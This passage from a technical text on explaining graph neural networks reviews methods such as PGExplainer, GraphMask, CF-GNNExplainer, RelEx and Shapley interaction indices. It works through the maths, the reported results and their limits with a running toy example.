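GNNExplainer starts again for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replaced the separate masks with a single small network, which they trained on many predictions at once. Their method, PGExplainer, keeps the mutual-information objective and the assumption that edges are independent, but it computes each edge's score from the representations that the GNN has already produced:

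$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i; z_j]\big).$$

The MLP is an ordinary feed-forward network, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the final representations of the nodes at the two ends of the edge. When the task is to explain a node's label, the MLP also takes that node's representation as input, because an edge can matter for one node's prediction but not another's.

PGExplainer also trains on randomly sampled masks. For each edge it draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and computes the weight

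$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1 - \epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. For an edge with a score of 2, an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.76 at a temperature of 1 and almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.1. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 gives 0.28 and almost exactly 0 at those temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero, the edge becomes fully present with probability 0.88 and absent otherwise. At low temperatures, the GNN therefore receives graphs that look much more like real ones than the half-weighted graphs of GNNExplainer. The formula has a gradient with respect to the score at any temperature above zero, so gradient descent can still learn the score.

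Once trained, the network explains a new prediction in one pass over the edges. Luo and colleagues measured it at up to 108 times the speed of GNNExplainer, not counting the time to train PGExplainer. They also reported that it recovered planted motifs better on every dataset they tried, though for MUTAG they counted amino groups as correct, the assumption that Tan and colleagues later rejected.

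Sharing one network removes some of the arbitrariness of separate runs, but it also limits which explanations are possible. If the bow tie lacks the edge dp and all nodes have identical features, the nodes a, b, c and d have identical representations. PGExplainer then has to give xa, bx, xc and dx the same score, and likewise ab and cd, so it cannot pick one triangle over the other.

PGExplainer also cannot represent the accurate answer, "xab or xcd". A distribution that returned each triangle half of the time would keep each of the six triangle edges with a probability of 0.5. But PGExplainer draws the edges independently, so at those probabilities only 23% of the sampled graphs contain a triangle. To preserve the prediction, it has to raise the probabilities of all six edges. Luo and colleagues suggest an optional penalty that encourages adjacent edges to be selected together, but they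 did not use it in their experiments.

### Masking messages layer by layer

An edge mask gives an edge the same weight in every layer, although the GNN may use it in only one. In the three-layer GNN that classifies node p, b's features reach p through three messages, from b to x in the first layer, from x to d in the second and from d to p in the third. The network computes 42 messages, since each of the seven edges carries one in each direction in every layer. A mask on messages can mark the three that form the path, while an edge mask can mark only the edges bx, dx and dp, not the layer in which each is used.

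Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, built such a method, GraphMask, for models that process language. For the message $m_{uv}^{(k)}$ from $u$ to $v$ in layer $k$, it computes

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}.$$

If the gate $z$ is 1, the message passes unchanged. If it is 0, GraphMask replaces the message with a baseline $b^{(k)}$, a learned vector shared by every message in the layer. GraphMask uses a baseline because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of those neighbours disappear. The node still receives the usual number of messages, but the replaced ones contain nothing specific to their senders.

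Unlike GNNExplainer's weights, the gates can also reach exactly zero. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that any weight above zero can let information through, so a low score in a soft mask does not guarantee that the model ignores the edge. They sample gates from a distribution that has a positive probability of exactly zero and still permits gradient descent. Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the change in the model's output within a chosen tolerance.

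A small network computes each gate from the two nodes' current representations and the message between them. It is trained on many examples and has no access to later layers or the final prediction. This restriction is meant to prevent what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias, where a search with access to the prediction finds a small set of edges that would produce it, even though the model used many more. PGExplainer's network does have access to later information, since it takes the final representations as input.

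They demonstrated the bias with a task whose solution they knew. Each graph was a star with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and a one-layer GNN had to predict whether one given colour was more common than another. The trained GNN was always right, which required counting every edge of both colours, so those edges were the expected explanation.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive deletion search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
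| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, trained on many graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

If black edges outnumber blue ones by five to three, a single black edge reproduces the answer, because one is more than zero. If blue edges are at least as common as black ones, an empty graph reproduces it. Methods that fit an explanation to each graph separately find these shortcuts. GNNExplainer failed here because the smallest subgraph that reproduces an answer wasn't what the model had used. Poor optimisation wasn't the cause, since the exhaustive search did no better. Soft masks weren't the cause either, since GraphMask also fails when it is fitted to each graph separately.

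The same pattern appeared in a model that answers questions by linking mentions of people and things across documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, just over half of them in the bottom layer, and changed accuracy by only 0.4%. GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer only 4.3% of its total score, yet removing that layer reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. This removal test doesn't depend on expectations about the right explanation, so it is better evidence against GNNExplainer than a missed motif would be.

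GraphMask also showed how the question-answering model used different kinds of link. One kind joins two mentions of the same thing, such as a name and a pronoun, and an earlier experiment had suggested that these links hardly mattered. In the whole dataset, 32.4% of them join mentions with identical wording, compared with 2.3% of those GraphMask kept. The model seems to have relied on these links where simple string matching could not connect the mentions.

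Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained GraphMask with five random seeds to see how much the gates depend on the seed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.65 on the question-answering model, and 0.79 and 0.74 on two models that label the roles of words in a sentence. This agreement is substantial, but retraining the explainer would still add some edges to the explanation and remove others.

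### When the graph loses its directions

Reversing an edge in a graph can change its meaning, as with a payment from one account to another. Many GNNs, including the standard GCN, are designed for a symmetric adjacency matrix, so developers often convert directed edges into undirected ones before training. In *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Sun, Li and Dong (2025) tested how this conversion affects explanations. They prepared two versions of the same data, one with every edge made undirected and one with a normalisation that keeps the directions. They trained a GNN on each version and applied GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to both.

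Some of the graphs were the usual synthetic ones, where edge direction doesn't matter. Others, called DiLink, consisted of two base graphs connected by one-way or two-way edges. The explanations were scored by the area under the ROC curve, with the planted pattern as the correct answer.

| Data | GNNExplainer, undirected | GNNExplainer, directed | PGExplainer, undirected | PGExplainer, directed |
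|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| DiLink-Motif | 0.793 | 0.914 | 0.778 | 0.905 |
| DiLink-Base | 0.777 | 0.905 | 0.769 | 0.895 |

Keeping edge directions raised the score by about 0.12 to 0.13 on the DiLink graphs and made almost no difference on BA-Shapes. Sun and colleagues conclude that discarding directions makes explanations less faithful. Their supporting proof is that the undirected graph is a function of the directed one, so neither it nor its best subgraph can contain more information about the label.

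The experiment doesn't isolate the explainer, though, because the GNN changed along with the data. A GNN trained on undirected payments never receives their directions, so a faithful explanation of its predictions would leave them out. The lower scores could come from an explainer that misdescribes the model or from a model that learned a worse rule. The scores also measure plausibility, meaning agreement with a planted pattern. Either way, the practical advice for an investigator tracing money is to keep the directions when training the model, because changing only the explainer would not bring them back.

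### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explainer reverses GNNExplainer's objective and looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, did this for node classification, using only edge deletions. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ is the number of deleted edges. While the altered graph still receives the original label, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the log-probability of that label, so reducing the loss makes the label less likely. Once the label changes, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ becomes zero and only the distance remains, which encourages the search to put edges back.

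The search starts with all edges and keeps one adjustable number for each. At every step, it passes these numbers through a sigmoid, deletes the edges whose result is below 0.5, and gives the remaining graph to the original GNN. The method saves this graph if the label has changed and no previously saved graph has fewer deleted edges. Each edge is either kept or deleted, so the GNN classifies the exact graph that the user sees, which avoids one weakness of GNNExplainer. The user also doesn't have to choose the size of the explanation.

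Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic datasets, where a node's label depends on whether it belongs to a planted motif. They considered an explanation correct if every deleted edge was inside the motif.

| Data | Edges in the computation graph | Nodes with no counterfactual found | Edges deleted | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 19 | 21% | 2.09 | 94% |
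| Tree-Grid | 34 | 7% | 1.47 | 96% |
| BA-Shapes | 1,106 | 39% | 2.39 | 96% |

When CF-GNNExplainer finds an explanation, it is small and mostly in the right place, but sometimes it finds none. A baseline that deleted edges at random changed the predicted label of every node in all three datasets, though in BA-Shapes it had to delete 503 edges on average. Every node therefore had a counterfactual by deletion. When CF-GNNExplainer found none, its search had failed, so an empty result doesn't mean that the prediction is stable.

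In the bow tie, the smallest counterfactual that deletes edges removes two, one from each triangle, and there are nine such pairs. Deleting the node x also changes the answer. That is one change if we count nodes but four if we count the edges that disappear with it, so we have to choose a unit before we can say which counterfactual is smallest.

A gradient search may not find any of the nine pairs. With the smooth version of the rule, every gradient is zero at the intact graph, because no single edge matters there. CF-GNNExplainer starts every number at 1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73. At those weights, the six triangle edges have equal gradients, so all six would fall below 0.5 in the same step and return together later. At best, the search would delete six edges, three times as many as necessary. A trained GNN would usually break the tie, since d has an extra neighbour, but redundant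 structures remain difficult for any search that relies on the effects of small changes.

The smallest change that flips the prediction also puts the altered graph just across the boundary between two labels, where a little noise may move it back. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) warns that input noise easily affects explanations of GNNs, and describes RCExplainer as a response to this problem. According to *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), RCExplainer models the regions in which the GNN gives each label and looks for edges whose removal robustly changes the prediction.

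### Combining the two objectives

Counterfactuals often leave out part of the structure that matters. In the tests that Tan and colleagues ran on Tree-Cycles, 87% of the edges that CF-GNNExplainer marked belonged to the planted cycle, but it marked only 47% of the cycle's edges. GNNExplainer, which had the advantage of knowing the cycle's size, reached 68% on both measures. Their own method, CF², optimises sufficiency and necessity together. For edges, the loss is

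$$\|M\|_1 + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1 - \alpha) L_c\big).$$

The size term $\|M\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's weights. The factual term $L_f$ is zero if the original label's probability on the explanation alone exceeds that of the strongest alternative by at least 0.5. The counterfactual term $L_c$ is zero if the strongest alternative leads by the same margin on the rest of the graph. With two labels, for both terms to be zero, the original label needs a probability of at least 75% on the explanation and at most 25% on the rest of the graph.

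Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6, which slightly favours sufficiency. When they varied it on two datasets, every intermediate value they tried gave better explanations than either objective alone. On Tree-Cycles, 85% of the edges CF² marked were in the cycle, and it found 74% of the cycle's edges without being given the cycle's size.

CF² has to use soft weights during the search, even though Tan and colleagues criticise GNNExplainer for using them. An edge with a weight of 0.5 is half in the explanation and half in the remainder, so the optimiser evaluates two graphs that cannot occur. CF² applies a threshold of 0.5 only at the end, to get a set of whole edges. The wide margins in the loss make it more likely that the conclusion still holds after this step, but they don't guarantee it.

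The bow tie also shows that the two conditions can select an unexpected explanation. Both triangles together satisfy them, but so do the four edges xa, ab, bx and cd. These edges contain a whole triangle, so they are enough for a positive answer, and removing them leaves no triangle. A size penalty favours this set over all six edges. The resulting explanation includes one whole triangle and a single edge of the other, and a reader could not guess why. It would still get perfect scores on Fid-, Fid+, PS and PN.

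### Adding edges and comparing real nodes

Deleting edges can explain a prediction that depends on something in the graph, but often not one that depends on something missing. Under the triangle rule, no deletion can turn a negative answer into a positive one, but adding bx to a graph with only xa and ab does. Lucic and colleagues motivate their work with a similar case, in which a model predicts that a candidate drug lacks a desirable property and a chemist wants to know the smallest change that would give it that property. If that change requires adding a chemical group, a method that only deletes edges cannot find it.

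*Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* describes earlier work on brain networks that used a greedy search to add and remove edges. *ATEX-CF* (2026) also does both, under a fixed budget, and borrows techniques from adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that make a model fail. Lucic and colleagues had already noted that attacks and counterfactuals both rely on minimal changes and differ mainly in purpose, and Luo and colleagues had warned that an attacker could use an explanation to find which edges to disturb. *ATEX-CF* reports better counterfactuals than earlier explainers and attack methods on synthetic and real data.

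Allowing a method to add edges makes the search much larger. The average computation graph in BA-Shapes has 1,106 edges but about 46,000 pairs of nodes that an edge could join. Adding edges also makes it easier to produce a graph that could not exist, such as a molecule with an impossible bond. Attack techniques are good at finding changes the model is sensitive to, including changes that exploit a quirk of the model. The resulting counterfactual can be faithful to the model but useless to a chemist who wants to know what to synthesise.

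Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification*, avoid impossible graphs by leaving the graph unchanged. They search the existing data for a node that closely resembles the one in question but receives a different label. In their example from a German credit dataset, the model approves a loan for customer 97. A conventional counterfactual changes the decision by removing three of the customer's four links. Their method instead returns customer 862, who has similar features and a similar neighbourhood but was classified differently.

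To compare two nodes, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly mix each node's features with those of its neighbours, much as a GNN does:

$$x_v^{(l+1)} = \alpha\, x_v^{(l)} + \frac{1 - \alpha}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} \cos\big(x_v^{(l)}, x_u^{(l)}\big)\, x_u^{(l)}.$$

Neighbours that resemble the node get more weight, and $\alpha$ controls how much of its own features the node keeps. The formula uses none of the GNN's learned parameters, so the same measure works for any GNN. The search then returns the most similar node with a different predicted label. Comparing the query node with every other node is slow on a large graph, so Qiu and colleagues built an index that rules out most candidates early.

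A real pair of similar customers who received different decisions is useful to an auditor, because the bank has to explain an actual difference in treatment and cannot dismiss the comparison as an artificial input. But the two customers usually differ in several ways, and the method doesn't identify which difference changed the label. To find out, someone would have to alter customer 97's features and links one by one and rerun the model after each change.

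## How can a relational model be explained from its outputs alone?

GNNExplainer and most other mask methods need access to the model's internals to get its gradients. An outside auditor may only be able to submit graphs and see the outputs. Even with internal access, GNNExplainer works only if the model accepts fractional edge weights, such as 0.5. Vu and Thai (2020) noted in *PGM-Explainer* that most GNN software libraries did not allow this. Some relational models, such as those built from logical rules, may have no gradients.

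The alternative is to fit a surrogate to the model's outputs on altered inputs, as LIME does for words. The obvious extension to relations treats each edge as a feature that is present or absent and fits a linear model to these features.

### Why a linear surrogate fits edges badly

Suppose LIME deletes each edge of the bow tie with probability one half and gives every altered graph the same weight. With enough samples, each of the six triangle edges gets a coefficient of 0.22 and dp gets 0. The ranking is right, but the linear model accounts for only 40% of the variance in the rule's outputs. Adding a term for every pair of edges raises this to 81%. The coefficients of these terms are 0.44 for two edges of the same triangle and −0.06 for two edges of different triangles, so they also show which edges belong together.

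Trained GNNs have the same problem, for a reason given by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*. They studied GCNs with ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between passing and blocking, the network only multiplies matrices. If all of them pass, a two-layer GCN computes

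$$F(X, A) = N(A)\,N(A)\,X\,W_0W_1,$$

where $N(A)$ holds the weights on the messages and $W_0$ and $W_1$ hold the learned parameters. The features $X$ occur once, so the output is linear in them while the edges stay fixed. The edges occur twice, so the output contains products of edges. With three layers, the influence of b's features on node p contains the product of the weights on bx, dx and dp, and a linear surrogate has no term for such a product.

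Wang and colleagues make an exception for single-layer networks, which they treat as linear in the edges too. That holds if the message weights are constant, as in a GIN, but in a GCN the weights depend on how many neighbours each node has. Deleting the edge dp from the bow tie raises the weight of d's message to x from 0.22 to 0.26, but only if dx is present, so the two edges interact even in one layer. Linearity in the features is also limited, because it holds only within regions that are usually tiny, and setting a feature to zero can move the input out of its region.

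Wang and colleagues also built a nonlinear surrogate, KEC, with one term for each number of steps that a message can travel:

$$p(X, A) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^\top N(A^k)\, X\, w_k.$$

Here $M$ is the number of layers in the GNN, $e$ selects the node to explain, and each entry of $A^k$ counts the $k$-step walks between two nodes. Only the coefficients $w_k$ have to be fitted. They scored a surrogate by comparing the change in its output with the change in the GNN's output when the graph is altered. This extends infidelity from edge scores to any function. When they deleted each edge of a Cora neighbourhood with probability 0.5, the squared error was 0.45 for a fitted linear surrogate and 0.06 for KEC.

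On BA-Shapes, however, the linear surrogate did better, with an error of 0.33 compared with 0.50 for KEC. This may be because the linear surrogate has a separate coefficient for every edge, whereas KEC has one for each node feature and number of steps, and all nodes in BA-Shapes have the same features. A nonlinear surrogate helps only if it has the right kind of nonlinearity and enough freedom to fit the model.

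### A GNN as the surrogate

RelEx, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a small GCN as the surrogate and explains a node's label in four steps.

1. Sample connected subgraphs of the node's computation graph by breadth-first search. Starting at the node, the search moves outwards and keeps each edge it reaches with a fixed probability.
2. Run the original model on each subgraph and record its output.
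3. Train a GCN, $g$, to reproduce these outputs. Its final output combines the results of all its layers.
4. Learn a mask $M$ over the edges by gradient descent on $g$, without using the original model.

Edges close to the node are sampled more often than distant ones. For node p of the bow tie and a probability of 0.5, edge dp appears in half of the subgraphs and edge dx in about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues want the samples to resemble the original neighbourhood, but a low probability would produce mostly small fragments of it.

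The fourth step minimises

$$L\big(\hat y,\ g(A \odot M)\big) + \Psi(M),$$

where $L$ measures how far the surrogate's output is from the predicted label and $\Psi$ penalises masks that keep many edges or nodes. One version of RelEx uses a sigmoid mask, as GNNExplainer does. The other uses the Gumbel-softmax, which samples weights close to 0 or 1 much as PGExplainer does. Zhang and colleagues prefer whole edges because the values in a sigmoid mask can be so close together that choosing a threshold requires knowing the right explanation already.

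RelEx can also produce several explanations. When it learns mask number $t$, it subtracts

$$\alpha_H \sum_{s<t} H\big(M^{(t)}, M^{(s)}\big)$$

from the loss, where $H$ is the cross-entropy between two masks. Cross-entropy is high when the masks disagree, so the term rewards a different selection of edges. For the bow tie, a second mask could then select xcd after the first had selected xab. The term rewards any difference, though, including the addition of an irrelevant edge such as dp.

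One molecule studied by Zhang and colleagues had an atom that belonged to both a five-sided and a six-sided ring. The first mask marked only the five-sided ring, and the second marked both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users choose the explanation that makes the most sense in their field. This is reasonable if all the masks are faithful to the model, but otherwise users are selecting for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

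### What RelEx achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared RelEx with GNNExplainer and with two methods that they adapted to graphs. A saliency map scores each edge by the gradient of the model's loss. Relational Anchors searches for a set of edges that keeps the prediction stable whichever other edges are present. It measures this with

$$\mathrm{Precision}(R) = \Pr\nolimits_{z}\big[\,1 - f(z)_{\hat y} < \delta\,\big],$$

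where $z$ is a random subgraph containing all of $R$, $f(z)_{\hat y}$ is the model's probability for the predicted label, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. This is a measure of sufficiency. If each remaining edge of the bow tie is present with a probability of one half, the triangle xab has a precision of 1, and the pair xa and ab has a precision of 0.56. Anchors needs only the model's outputs and no surrogate, but its search requires many runs of the model.

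The first test used a three-layer GCN to distinguish tree nodes from nodes in attached grids in Tree-Grid, a synthetic graph. The second used a hinge-loss Markov random field, a model built from weighted logical rules, on a graph of trees, grids and random networks.

| Method | AUC, GCN | Infidelity, GCN | AUC, rule model | Infidelity, rule model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.435 | 0.1199 | not applicable | not applicable |
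| Relational Anchors | 0.507 | 0.1110 | 0.522 | 0.0396 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.567 | 0.0885 | not applicable | not applicable |
| RelEx, sigmoid | 0.547 | 0.0893 | 0.708 | 0.0310 |
| RelEx, Gumbel | 0.587 | 0.0884 | 0.628 | 0.0320 |

RelEx had the best AUC on Tree-Grid, but its 0.587 is only modestly above the 0.5 that random scores would achieve. Its infidelity differed from GNNExplainer's by 0.0001, which is too small to matter. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer was ahead by a similarly small margin, with 0.0556 against 0.0557. Overall, RelEx did about as well as GNNExplainer with less access to the model, and neither did well on Tree-Grid.

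The rule model is a better argument for RelEx, because methods that need gradients cannot explain it. However, the AUC of 0.708 is harder to interpret. Under the rules, if A has a category and a link joins A to B, then B probably has it too, with similar rules for two and three links. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the categories of half the nodes, so a faithful explanation would identify the links that lead to those nodes. But they compared the masks with the structure that the explained node belongs to, such as its grid, which only partly overlaps with those links.

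RelEx is also slow. As *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* notes, it has to build a new dataset and a new surrogate for every explanation.

### Two places where the explanation can go wrong

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* criticises RelEx for combining several approximations, which it says makes the explanations less convincing. Infidelity shows how these approximations add up. Let $\Delta f$ be the fall in the original model's output when some edges are deleted, $\Delta g$ the fall in the surrogate's output, and $s$ the sum of the deleted edges' scores. The error of the explanation is then

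$$\Delta f - s = (\Delta f - \Delta g) + (\Delta g - s).$$

The difference $\Delta f - \Delta g$ is a fitting error, which arises when the surrogate doesn't behave like the model. The difference $\Delta g - s$ is a reading error, which arises when the mask doesn't describe the surrogate. LIME has no reading error because its explanation is the surrogate's own coefficients, but its fitting error can be large on edges. RelEx uses a more flexible surrogate to reduce the fitting error, but its mask introduces a reading error.

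Infidelity measures only the sum of the fitting and reading errors, which can cancel. If the surrogate's output falls by 0.3 more than the model's, and the scores predict a fall 0.3 smaller than the surrogate's, the total is zero. Zhang and colleagues report no separate measure of how well their surrogate fits the model. GNNExplainer masks the original model directly, so it has no fitting error. RelEx's nearly equal infidelity might mean that its surrogate fits well, or that reading errors dominate in both methods, for instance because a mask's weights are on the wrong scale to predict changes in output.

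A result from Wang and colleagues shows how large a reading error can be without a surrogate. On Cora, they compared GNNExplainer's soft mask with the subgraph left after removing all edges with weights below 0.5. Under random edge deletions, the error was 0.11 for the soft mask and 0.53 for the subgraph. RelEx's sigmoid version has a further difficulty because its surrogate learns from subgraphs with whole edges but must then evaluate fractional ones.

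One can measure the fitting error with little extra work by setting aside some of the altered graphs, running both models on them and comparing the outputs. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to do so, with a result linking how well a surrogate imitates the GNN to how faithful the resulting explanations are. Its surrogate is a simplified GNN, and the node scores come from solving a convex optimisation problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

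Making a surrogate easier to interpret can make it a less accurate imitation of the original model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, argue that gradients become unreliable on small, sparse subgraphs because the model was trained on complete graphs. They repeatedly retrain a surrogate on the weighted graphs that the explainer produces and report better explanations on several benchmarks. This should make the surrogate easier to interpret on such graphs, but if the original model behaves erratically there, a surrogate that behaves sensibly no longer imitates it.

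### Pair scores when no graph is given

Borisov and Kasneci kept the linear surrogate but changed its inputs from single features to relations. Their method, Relational Local Explanations (RLE), makes thousands of variants of an image or sentence by shuffling its patches or words and replacing some with copies of others. For each variant, it builds an adjacency matrix recording which pieces are next to each other. A sparse linear regression then predicts the model's output from these matrices, and its coefficients form the $n \times n$ matrix of pair scores. An image with 49 patches has 1,176 pairs, and RLE used 5,000 variants per image.

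The pair scores mix individual effects with joint ones, so they do not measure interaction in the sense of the second difference $\delta_{ij}F$. For example, a model might respond only to whether the word "awful" is present. Some rearrangements lack that word because a copy of another word has replaced it. Whenever "awful" is next to "design", it is also present, so the pair helps to predict the output and can get a score even though the two words don't interact. Borisov and Kasneci also use the scores to measure individual effects, defining the importance of a single feature as the average of its row in the matrix.

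They also assume that relations are symmetric. This is correct for the second difference, which doesn't depend on the order of $i$ and $j$, but neighbouring words in a sentence do have an order. "Ann owes Ben" and "Ben owes Ann" contain the same unordered neighbouring pairs, so the surrogate must predict the same output for both. Borisov and Kasneci say that the method could easily include direction.

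Borisov and Kasneci favor shuffling because it keeps each piece intact, whereas they say LIME and SHAP remove or replace information and so produce inputs unlike the training data. They call shuffling a weak perturbation and argue that local details matter more than global structure. But shuffling may just produce a different kind of unusual input. A photograph cut into shuffled squares has edges that no camera would record, and a sentence with its words in random order is also unnatural. Borisov and Kasneci cite networks that learn by solving jigsaws of image patches, but the standard ResNet-50 image classifier they explained had no such training.

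The quantitative test removed segments of 50 ImageNet images in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. RLE scored 0.434, LIME 0.421, SHAP 0.368 and a random ordering 0.179 (higher is better). The reported spread for RLE is 0.23. If that is the standard deviation across images, the standard error of its average is about 0.03, more than twice its lead over LIME. The test also ranks segments individually, so it provides no evidence about the pairs.

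Borisov and Kasneci acknowledge that no clear measure exists for relational explanations, and one of their examples shows why this matters. For the sentence "I do not like their customer support", RLE's most negative pairs were "not, support" and "do, not". Integrated Hessians, a method based on second derivatives, selected "like, their". Neither method selected "not, like", the pair most readers would expect. This could be a fault in both methods or reflect how the model works, and the removal test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

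### Surrogates over features and nodes

GraphLIME has a similar name to these methods, but its explanations contain no relations. To explain one node's label, Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, collect the features and predictions of the real nodes within a few steps of it. They alter nothing, so "local" here refers to nearby nodes. GraphLIME then selects features by minimising

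$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\bar L - \sum_k \beta_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2 + \rho\,\|\beta\|_1, \qquad \beta_k \ge 0.$$

The matrix $\bar L$ records how similar the predictions are for each pair of nodes, and $\bar K^{(k)}$ records how similar their values of feature $k$ are. A feature gets a high weight $\beta_k$ if nodes with similar values also receive similar predictions, even when the relationship is not linear. The penalty $\rho$ removes weak features. For a paper in Cora, the explanation is a short list of words. If all nodes have identical features, which is possible in the bow tie, GraphLIME has nothing to select.

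Huang and colleagues tested whether explanations help users distrust predictions that depend on features marked as unreliable. With ten features per explanation on Cora, GraphLIME had an F1 score of 95.3%, compared with 89.3% for LIME and 77.6% for GNNExplainer. The comparison is unfair to GNNExplainer because the simulated user rejected a prediction if GNNExplainer listed even one unreliable feature. For GraphLIME and LIME, the user rejected a prediction only if removing the unreliable features changed the output of an approximating linear model. Since 30% of the features were unreliable, a random list of ten would avoid them all only about 3% of the time.

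*Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (Toyokuni and Yamada, 2023) extends GraphLIME to graph structure. The method randomly deletes nodes or edges and uses the presence of each as a feature. One version of its penalty selects nodes in predefined groups, and another encourages adjacent nodes to have similar weights. These penalties make connected explanations more likely, but the fitted model still adds up a separate term for each node and has no term for joint effects.

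PGM-Explainer, by contrast, can show that one node matters only in combination with another. Vu and Thai repeatedly select random nodes, replace their features with the average over all nodes, and record which nodes they changed and whether predictions changed noticeably. They then use statistical tests to discard nodes that seem unrelated to the target. From the remaining data, PGM-Explainer learns a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. In one example, the network gave a node a 47.2% probability of receiving its predicted label, which rose to 65.8% once the state of one neighbour was known.

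Vu and Thai designed one synthetic dataset so that no single neighbour determines a node's label. On it, PGM-Explainer found 95.3% of the expected nodes, compared with 74.1% for SHAP and 61.2% for GNNExplainer. This supports their argument that additive scores do not suit such cases, although the percentages measure agreement with a planted motif.

The arrows in the Bayesian network represent statistical dependence between nodes in the altered data, not edges of the input graph. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* criticizes PGM-Explainer for ignoring the graph's edges. PGM-Explainer changes only features, so it would find nothing to explain in the bow tie, where the answer depends entirely on edges.

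The tests that discard nodes can also remove a relation that matters. Suppose a model checks whether two linked accounts are registered in the same country, and they are. Changing one account's features alters the answer, but replacing both accounts' features with the same average makes them match again. If PGM-Explainer changes each account with a probability of one half, the answer changes half the time whether or not a given account was changed. Each account therefore appears unrelated to the prediction, and the tests discard both. Vu and Thai prove that their selection keeps every relevant node, but the proof assumes that some Bayesian network exactly matches the independences in the data, and no network does so for these two accounts.

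## How is credit divided among edges that matter only together?

PGM-Explainer discards the two linked accounts because changing either one makes no difference on average. Shapley values would also give them no credit. Write $F(T)$ for the model's output when only the accounts in the set $T$ keep their own features, with 1 for matching countries and 0 for a mismatch. The output is 1 when both accounts or neither keep their features, and 0 when only one does. The first account added to $T$ therefore lowers the output by 1, and the second raises it by 1. Each account comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is zero. The second difference for the pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, so a pairwise score detects the joint effect.

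In game theory, whatever receives credit is a player. On a graph, the players can be edges, nodes or whole subgraphs. With $n$ players in the set $N$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(T \cup i) - F(T)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the players in $T$ come before $i$. The Shapley interaction index averages the second difference $\delta_{ij}F(T)$ in the same way, as if $i$ and $j$ arrived together as one player:

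$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}F(T).$$

Grabisch and Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999, and *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) applies it to GNNs. A positive index means that two players complement each other, and a negative one means that they partly replace each other.

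### Edges or nodes as players

The players are the seven edges of the bow tie. The edge xa completes its triangle if it arrives after ab and bx, which happens in a third of the orders. In a sixth of all orders, xa arrives after all five other triangle edges, so the triangle xcd is already complete and xa adds nothing. The Shapley value of xa is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6.

For the pair xa and ab, the second difference is 1 if bx is present and triangle xcd is incomplete, and 0 otherwise. The edge bx comes before the pair in half of the orders, and all four other triangle edges come before the pair in a fifth of them, so the index is 1/2 − 1/5 = 3/10. For xa and cd, the second difference is −1 if the other four triangle edges are present, since either edge then completes a triangle and adding the other changes nothing. It is 0 otherwise, so the index is −1/5.

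When the players are nodes, removing one also removes its edges. Node x completes a triangle if it arrives after both a and b or after both c and d, so its credit is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/5 = 7/15.

| Players | Shapley values | Interaction within a triangle | Interaction across triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1/6 for each triangle edge, 0 for dp | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| Nodes | 7/15 for x, 2/15 each for a, b, c and d, 0 for p | 1/4 | −1/4 |

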